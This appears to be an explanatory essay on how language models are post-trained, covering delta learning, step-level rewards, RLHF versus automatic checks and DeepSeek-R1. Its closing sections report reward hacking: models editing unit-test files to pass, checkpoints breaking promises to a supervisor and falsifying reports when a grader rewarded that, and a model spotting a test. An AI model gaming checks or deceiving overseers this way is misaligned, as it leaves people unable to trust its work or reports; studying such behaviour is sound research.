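### Measuring an ability by the length of its key

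Part of this dispute came from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with task complexity, which they define as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. On their version of the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program has free use of a pretrained model.

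Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the shortest one's length. Some of the researchers' programs put a few examples in front of each question, some fine-tune the model on a small stored dataset, and some add a small set of extra weights. The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store, so examples the model predicts well take few bits.

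Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. None of the programs tested got a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter network above 1.1%.

A few hundred bytes can do this because they only have to select a way of responding that the base model can already produce. Suppose the model has a thousand equally likely ways to continue the bakery problem, such as more exam questions or a forum argument, and only one is a careful worked solution. Selecting the worked solution takes about ten bits. The same ten bits work for the next word problem too, because they specify how to respond and the model does the arithmetic each time.

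InstructGPT's rankings could therefore have carried enough information to elicit a good deal of reasoning, but few of the prompts were multi-step problems.

A short program may still be very hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the data and computing used to search for it. The combination of a safe may be only 20 bits long, but a thief without it faces about a million possibilities. Developers therefore can't use the program's length to work out how many labels to collect. A short program also doesn't mean that the behaviour was within the model's practical reach before training, which is the test that Li and Liu propose for separating elicitation from creation.

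Some of the same results also cast some doubt on the idea that post-training only brings out abilities a model already has. The researchers' best score on GSM8K with the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and it required a program of about six gigabytes. With the post-trained version they reached 82.8%. Neither the size of that program nor the 24-point gap looks superficial. Still, this isn't proof of a new ability, because a better program for the pretrained version may exist and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

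Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer their critics by making the hypothesis a matter of degree. They accept that high performance may need a long program, and they decline to set a length at which adaptation stops being superficial. They also reject the narrower measure in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts as superficial only what a model can do after its output layer is retrained. Reasoning tasks fail that test, but retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model because it produces programs that are both long and inaccurate. Their answer is reasonable, but no single result could refute the hypothesis in this form.

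### Preference pairs that no person judged

A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information. That is all the comparison adds if the policy wrote both answers. But if other models wrote them, the answers also add information of their own, and a preference algorithm such as DPO can learn from it whether or not a person made the choice.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took this to an extreme. They wanted to improve the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 without using any model larger than 3 billion parameters to write or judge answers. For each of about 271,000 prompts, they took one answer from a small model and another from an even smaller model of the same family. They always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without looking at it, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the results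 on GSM8K.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Score of the model behind the preferred answers | Tülu 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66.2% | 76.0% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 75.7% | 76.0% → 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77.7% | 76.0% → 83.4% |

The first row is the most surprising, because the model improved when trained to prefer answers from a model that scored ten points lower. Imitation can't easily explain this, since Tülu's scores fell when Geng and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on answers from weaker models.

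The best of these datasets raised the average score across 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judging by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. The gain on MATH, a harder set of problems, is less surprising than the gains on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH, so Tülu's rise from 31.2% to 42.6% may have come from learning a stronger model's methods.

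No human judged the pairs, and the labels contained almost no information because a single rule, "prefer the larger model", determined all of them. Tülu learned from the differences between the two models' texts. The rule was also fairly accurate. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of pairs, and training on those labels gave a similar average score.

A simpler experiment shows how a model can go beyond both answers in its training pairs. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six sections with bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three such sections to answers with two. The number of sections rose to 81 rather than falling to three, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the number dropped to about one. A comparison shows the model which way to change, but not how far. Going beyond the examples helps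 when the change is towards fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it could do harm when the change only makes answers look more careful.

Geng and colleagues also prove that such learning can work for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts examples into two classes. Each classifier corresponds to an arrow, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. Let a be the cosine of that angle for the student, and let c and r be the cosines for the teachers whose labels the student should prefer and reject. Training moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the second, and for a suitable length of training it very probably helps if

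(c − r)(1 − a²) > a × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. If a = 0.8, c = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers about 70% and 63%. The left side is then 0.072, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.09. When the arrows have many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so the overlap is usually close to zero.

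A language model is far more complicated, but the condition suggests when training on human preferences might fail. If a model already tends to write polished wrong answers and raters prefer polish, the preferred answers share the model's main error, so the overlap is large and training makes the error worse.

### Pairs built for reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model that already wrote out long reasoning. They first compared two sources of preference pairs. One paired right and wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, separated by an automatic check. The other paired unchecked answers from a weak 7-billion-parameter model with those from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model. The two sources led to similar gains in mathematics.

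They then tested whether the preferred answer has to be correct. They built four kinds of preference pair from a single smaller model's solutions to 3,500 problems, and trained a separate copy of Nemotron-8B on each kind. Before this training, Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Training on pairs that preferred right answers to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, and training on pairs that preferred one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%. The other two kinds, one of which preferred wrong answers to right ones, produced scores in between.

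Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what a model learns from a preference pair is about the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The result with reversed pairs makes this doubtful, because if preferring wrong answers to right ones also helps, some of the gain may come from further training on this kind of text, whatever the labels. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, reversing the preference lowered the average score. Training on the same pairs with the preferred solution chosen at random would show how much the labels contributed. The gain of 0.8 points from pairs of wrong answers is also so small that another training run might not reproduce it.

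Lee and colleagues have better evidence from a later experiment, although it still relied on another model to rate each solution on five qualities. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one quality did about as well as training on all 16,500 pairs. The most useful quality was whether each step followed from the one before.

Preference pairs may also teach more when the wrong answer is convincing. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look sound but end in the wrong answer. Their reward model gave one of these 3.34 points and a correct solution 3.21. When they used such solutions as the rejected answers in DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved by an average of 2.03% over seven tests. Using ordinary wrong answers as the rejected answers did not consistently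 help.

This makes sense, since a pair whose result is easy to predict carries very little information. It is also a problem for human feedback, because raters are most likely to misjudge the pairs that teach the most about reasoning. Di and colleagues avoided this problem by using an answer key.

### Supervisors weaker than the model

Raters face the same difficulty whenever a model becomes better at a task than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the gap this closed between the small model's performance and the larger model's performance when trained on correct labels.

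On standard language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model that supplied its training labels. When the labels came from a model no better than GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance with a training method that let it keep confident answers when the labels disagreed. The labels were enough to specify the task, and GPT-4 already had the ability to do it.

Results were much worse for reward modelling, the case closest to RLHF. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and the larger model usually closed only about 10% of the gap. If the small model predicted 60% of choices correctly and the larger one could have reached 70% with human labels, it would reach only about 61% with the small model's labels. A strong model trained on a weak judge's labels evidently doesn't always learn what the judge should have preferred.

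The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for human supervision. People make different mistakes from small models, and pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. Geng and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that preference labels on human-level answers might help to train models beyond human level, because their method needs a reliable difference between two answers but doesn't need either to be good. Someone still has to know which answer is better, and model size won't be a useful guide if no available model can do the task.

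### Marking each step

A rater can also say more than which answer is better. For a five-step solution to the bakery problem, a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. If the rater instead names the first wrong step, or says that there is none, there are six possible results and up to 2.6 bits. The extra information is modest but useful, because it identifies which part of the solution to change.

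*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They showed people a problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was correct. For each test problem, the policy wrote 96 solutions and the reward model helped to choose one.

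The last column of the table shows how often a solution with the correct final answer contained a wrong step.

| How the policy was trained | What the reward model learned from | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Worked solutions | Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
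| Worked solutions | Human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then reward model | Final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then reward model | Human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The best previous results were 16.8% and 14.0%, so the improvement in the steps was large. But reward models trained on human step labels did no better than those trained on final answers. The difference between 3.5% and 4.4% is about two solutions out of the 200 that people checked from each system. Worked solutions written by people made a much clearer difference (first two rows).

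As a partial explanation, Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. On easy problems, sound steps may predict a correct answer so well that a model learns to recognize them without step labels.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The reward models started from the GPT-4 base model. People marked each step of a solution to a MATH problem as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because each label had only three options, the full set contains at most 158 kilobytes of information.

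According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from a second phase, in which people labeled wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. These solutions had already failed a check against an answer key, so the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random ones.

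The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution from a large set of attempts on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It also did better than two other methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. Choosing from 100 attempts at each question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The reward model trained on final answers had learned from about ten times as many solutions.

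Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers ran a stricter comparison with smaller models. They trained these on the same solutions and varied only the labels, which came from their large step-trained reward model instead of from people. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

This is the strongest historical case of human judgement teaching a model something about reasoning. People labelled where solutions went wrong, and the reward model trained on those labels learned to find mistakes in new solutions, including solutions to physics and chemistry questions, even though all its labels came from mathematics. But it learned to check reasoning rather than produce it. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the reward model could only pick correct solutions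 that the other model could already write.

Developers have since looked for ways to label steps without people. A common method has the model finish a solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts that continue from "The bakery sells 120 rolls in the morning" reach the known answer of $36, that step gets a label of 0.75. The label also depends on how well the model finishes the solution, so a sound step can get a low label because the model fails later.

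Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judging a half-finished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. A preference between two unfinished solutions therefore partly reflects a guess about how they will end, and shouldn't be treated only as a reward for the steps already written.

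Other models now supply many step labels as well. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. The researchers checked 50 of the system's attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. In a separate check, a stronger model agreed almost perfectly with the labels on whether answers were correct, but barely more often than chance on whether a reasoning step added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that check, but they matter most here.

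Mathematical proofs can be checked more reliably. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model to process proofs written in ordinary English. These labels serve the same purpose as those Lightman and colleagues paid people to provide, but they don't require paying experts or relying on uncertain labels from a model.

A reward model that scores individual steps can make errors no matter who labelled its data, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection and replaces the learned reward model with rules that a program can check at each step.

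## What changed when automatic checks replaced human preferences

In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that RLHF is "just barely RL". In his view, it rewards a language model for answers that look good to people rather than for succeeding at its task, as real reinforcement learning would. Less than six months later, DeepSeek published detailed results from a model it had trained with automatic checks instead of human preferences.

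### A Go program trained on opinions

Karpathy's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. It played against itself and learned from who won. *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, retells his thought experiment of training it with RLHF instead. People would compare board positions and pick the ones they liked. After about 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate their choices, and the program would learn to reach positions that scored well. In his post, excerpted by Willison (2024), Karpathy calls a language model's reward model "just a vibe check" and warns that the policy soon learns to game it.

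More human comparisons would make the reward model better at imitating people, but they wouldn't correct people's misjudgements of positions. The result of a finished game is free of these misjudgements and stays correct however strong the program becomes.

Nobody ran this experiment, and such a program might still become superhuman. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions by criteria that its engineers had worked out with a grandmaster's help. It could correct many of its misjudgements by searching many moves ahead under the rules of chess. The first version of AlphaGo also had human guidance, since it began by imitating human games. Only a later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with self-play.

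Language is harder to search than Go. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe trying a search method modelled on AlphaGo's. There were far too many possible continuations to explore, and the researchers struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

The analogy also fails for tasks without a winner, such as Karpathy's own examples of summarising an article and telling a joke. The goal of a joke is people's reaction itself, so there is no final score that developers could use instead. Another of his examples, rewriting a Java program in Python, is closer to Go because a developer can run both versions and compare the results. Karpathy's argument is therefore strongest for problems like the bakery's, where everyone can like an answer that is wrong.

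### One group of eight answers

Training on verifiable rewards gives a language model something like the result of a game. DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. With a mixed group of answers to the bakery problem, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. A program compares each final total with $36 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two answers match.
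3. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer therefore gets a value, called its advantage, of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
4. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The updated policy then writes new answers.

If a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. With six correct answers out of eight, these are +0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore gives more weight to each answer of the rarer kind, which means correct answers when the model mostly fails and wrong answers when it mostly succeeds.

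GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. To keep a single update from going too far, it gives no further credit for raising a good answer's ratio past a set limit. Guo and colleagues found that a low limit stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

Lambert points out in *Lecture 5* that RLHF and training with automatic checks can use the same algorithms, so the main difference is the source of the reward. When raters liked polish, they gave the neat but wrong answer of $72 the highest score, whereas an automatic check gives it no reward. But the check gives the correct answer of $36 the same reward whether the model reached it by luck or by sound reasoning.

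### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to test how well a model could learn to reason from automatic checks alone. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for a correct answer and for keeping to that format. They did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

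Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A person checking one answer every five minutes would need more than 200 years of full-time work to check them all.

On the 2024 AIME competition, the model's accuracy with one try per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The word counts are weaker evidence of better reasoning than the scores, because inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made another model worse.

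R1-Zero received no human reasoning examples after pretraining, but it had seen many during pretraining. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could have learned habits of reasoning from this text.

They therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its makers' instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Copying from earlier reasoning models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

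The results still depended heavily on the base model. In early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, the same approach produced no meaningful gain on AIME. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning elicits an existing ability better than the idea that it creates one from nothing.

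### Scores at each stage of R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It switched between English and Chinese within one solution, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, and tested three intermediate versions:

- For Dev1, the team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand solutions from R1-Zero. They kept only correct ones, which people and another model then rewrote in a more conversational style.
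- For Dev2, they trained Dev1 with automatic checks, plus a reward for staying in one language.
- For Dev3, they returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 of these were reasoning solutions, sampled from the model that the previous stage had produced and filtered for correctness.
- For R1 itself, they trained Dev3 with both automatic checks and preference rewards.

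The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model with more conventional post-training. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a version of GPT-4 to compare answers to open-ended requests, so they measure an AI judge's preferences.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
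| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first two columns show that one model can reason better than another yet give less appealing answers. R1-Zero scored twice as high as V3 on AIME but about a third as high on AlpacaEval. Part of that low score may come from presentation alone, because the judge saw only the summary after the reasoning, and R1-Zero's summaries gave just the final answer.

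Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so its lower AIME score (59.0% compared with 77.9%) does not show that further training damaged R1-Zero. A few thousand examples had raised the base model's score from roughly 16% to 59%. With 800,000 examples, imitation alone reached 78.1%, slightly above R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks had found the solutions, but another copy of the model could learn from them without reinforcement learning.

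A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's examples. Human demonstrations may teach a model less than R1's examples do. Guo and colleagues suggest that people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn.

Making the model's output more readable lowered its scores on some tests. R1-Zero scored 88.1 on the Chinese olympiad, higher than any later version, and 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1.

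Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for R1's results. On AIME problems from 2025, which came out after its training, it solved 75%.

V3 is an imperfect comparison for judging the effect of the reward. Its post-training also included reinforcement learning, its training data was different, and it doesn't write out long reasoning. The length of the reasoning matters a lot. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Using more tokens on separate attempts helped much less. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 could use its extra tokens to find and correct a mistake within a single attempt.

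### A rising reward and a falling test score

Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, because longer training on a learned preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

In one example, a model was trained against a reward model for helpfulness, and its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces fell. This is overoptimisation, and it made the model worse at complex reasoning. It illustrates Karpathy's warning that RLHF can't be run for long.

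However, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged all 66,000 pairs of answers that this reward model learned from, and none of the questions called for complex reasoning. The result is good evidence that a preference score can rise while reasoning gets worse, but only indirect evidence about human raters. It comes from a single curve for a single test. It also does not show that the model was exploiting errors, since a model trained on general requests may also lose some programming skill through lack of practice.

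The final stage as a whole did no such harm. Between Dev3 and R1, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the Codeforces rating by 283. AIME rose by 1.7 points, about half a problem out of 30. The preference rewards probably account for much of the AlpacaEval gain, but this can't be confirmed without scores for a model from just before the last 400 steps, which weren't published. A second run that used only automatic checks in those steps would have isolated the effect of the preference rewards.

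R1 shows that a capable base model can become much better at mathematics without any human preferences, but not what the same amount of training on careful human judgements of correctness would have done.

### Training on both signals at once

Developers still want models that people like using, so they combine the two kinds of reward. The simplest way is to divide the prompts between them. In the last 400 steps of R1's training, an automatic check scored answers to mathematics problems, while a reward model scored responses to requests such as writing a poem.

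The order of training matters too. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the South Korean company NAVER Cloud reports that its model's reasoning became slightly worse when RLHF followed training with automatic checks. The team cites a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3. They then put prompts for both kinds of training in every batch, which they say preserved the gains from each. They give no figures for the loss or the recovery.

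The cause and remedy are probably much the same as for InstructGPT's alignment tax, except that NAVER mixed in problems with answers instead of the ordinary text OpenAI used.

Developers use the KL penalty differently when training with automatic checks than with human preferences. NAVER's team dropped it for training with checks because it discouraged exploration and required extra computing, but set its coefficient, β, to 0.1 for RLHF to keep training stable. According to Lambert, most developers who train on single-turn mathematics problems have also dropped the penalty, since a check is harder to overoptimise than a reward model. Some are now bringing it back for agents that work through long tasks.

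Both DeepSeek and NAVER also show only the final answer to the reward model that judges helpfulness, so the language model gains nothing by making its reasoning look appealing. On the bakery problem, the working can be untidy as long as the total is right. This removes one way a preference for polished writing could distort the reasoning, although the final answer can still mislead.

Later systems follow the same general plan. Lambert's survey includes GLM-4.5, from July 2025, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, went through supervised fine-tuning, training with automatic checks in several environments, and RLHF. Lambert considers the clean division between human feedback and verifiable rewards useful for teaching but rare in practice.

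### Judging answers without an answer key

For most requests to a chat model, a program cannot check whether the response is correct. Developers have tried to judge these responses more reliably by writing down the criteria, using another model as the judge, and having that model reason before it gives a verdict.

A rubric divides a vague judgement into smaller ones. For the parent who asks about fever medicine, it might give one point each for a correct dose, a warning about the daily maximum, advice on when to see a doctor, and plain language. An answer that gets only the dose wrong would score 3, and one that gets only the dose and the warning right would score 2, so the dangerous answer would win. If the correct dose were worth five points, the safer answer would win by 6 to 3. GRPO can use these totals just as it uses ones and zeros, but it will train the model towards whatever the rubric's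 author decided was important.

In AI feedback, a model applies such criteria in place of a rater. For example, DeepSeek instructed V3 to label preference pairs by first writing its own answer to the request. V3 then had to compare both candidates with that answer, correct any mistakes, and consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant, concise and, where it mattered, creative. It chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, randomizing the order of the answers, and kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to avoid rewarding length.

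These instructions combine a simple rubric with a judge that, unlike a conventional reward model, reasons before scoring. Writing out a solution first should help with the bakery problem, because the solution can show that $72 is wrong, but why it would help with judging a joke is less clear.

DeepSeek's experience supports this distinction. To select some of R1's fine-tuning examples, the team gave V3 a reference answer and had it explain its analysis before marking a solution correct or incorrect. Guo and colleagues report that judging against a known answer resists reward hacking well when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, but doesn't extend easily to long or open-ended writing. Reasoning seems to help a judge most when the question has a definite answer.

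R1's gains on open-ended requests, as measured by AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, are encouraging but should be discounted somewhat because AI judges supplied both the training preferences and the test results. DeepSeek also took the instructions V3 used to judge responses in training from Arena-Hard, so R1 was trained to meet criteria close to that test's own.

Human votes are somewhat reassuring. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare two unnamed models, R1 tied for first place in January 2025 in the ranking that adjusted for length and formatting. That ranking reflects everything that went into R1, including its reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI feedback.

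An earlier paper, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), gives another reason for caution. It examined the common practice of fine-tuning a model on answers from a weaker teacher, such as GPT-3.5, and then training it on judgements from a stronger critic, such as GPT-4. Almost all the improvement from the second step came from the critic being a stronger model than the teacher, rather than from the use of feedback. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than the two-step process.

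That explanation fits R1 less well. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, while its judge, V3, scored 70.0, so R1 can't simply have been catching up with V3. But R1 also used long reasoning and was trained on another 800,000 examples, and nobody has published a version trained on those examples and V3's own answers but not on V3's judgements.

### What people still decide

R1's developers needed far fewer judgements of individual answers than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but they made many decisions about what to reward. They collected 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, all with answers that people had already worked out. They left out proofs because they had no good way to check them. The proof assistant Lean can check formal proofs, though people still have to vet the formal statement of what is being proved.

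Developers also choose how hard the problems should be. Lambert reports that many developers sample answers in advance and keep the problems the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time. Before training, NAVER's team removed problems that the model always or never solved, then continued to discard such problems as the model improved. The continued filtering brought substantial extra benefit, since a problem that was useful at the start can become too easy.

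An automatic check for code takes more work to build than one for a numerical answer. DeepSeek had 7,655 contest problems from two programming sites but not the sites' own tests. A model wrote candidate tests, and the team ran them on programs that people had submitted to the contests. They threw out any test that a correct program failed, then selected tests that caught incorrect programs. The resulting check was automatic, but building it depended on correct and incorrect programs written by many people.

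Some human preferences can be written as formulas. For example, DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language is the share of words in that language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent with little effect on mathematics and a small loss on coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find such answers easier to read, a choice that no automatic check could have made.

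Finally, someone has to make sure the check still measures the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks with a reward for passing unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. A wrong program that passes because the model changed the tests resembles the polished $72 answer, except that an automatic check accepted it rather than a person.

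### Models that follow the grader

A model might also learn something more general than a trick for one set of tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether training makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what the user wants whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

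They therefore generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to write in the grader's preferred style, as described in its documents, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' preferences do.

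To measure that influence, they compared how often the two copies used a given style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the opposite),

where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the grader's preference prevails. Using documents about the grader alone would not have worked, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

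The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during training relative to that of each alternative: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between those alternatives changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to any preference it read about.

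In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
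|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to do so. In contrast, documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost eliminated the behaviour. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. An evaluator who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

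Tests on models with known aims give the method some support. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified the right aim. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, where the grader scored slightly higher on three of four tests. Results for the two models that had learned to edit their tests also shifted as expected. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

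The study covers a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker on some tests than on others. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. Because they had no matching run trained on human preferences, the results don't establish that automatic checks encourage this behaviour more than raters do. Training on human approval can also teach a model to please whoever judges it, as sycophancy shows.

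The results give developers a reason to audit the model as well as the check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, recommends testing checkpoints during training as well as after deployment. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is not a reliable test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model identified the conflict as a test in its written reasoning and produced the code that users preferred.
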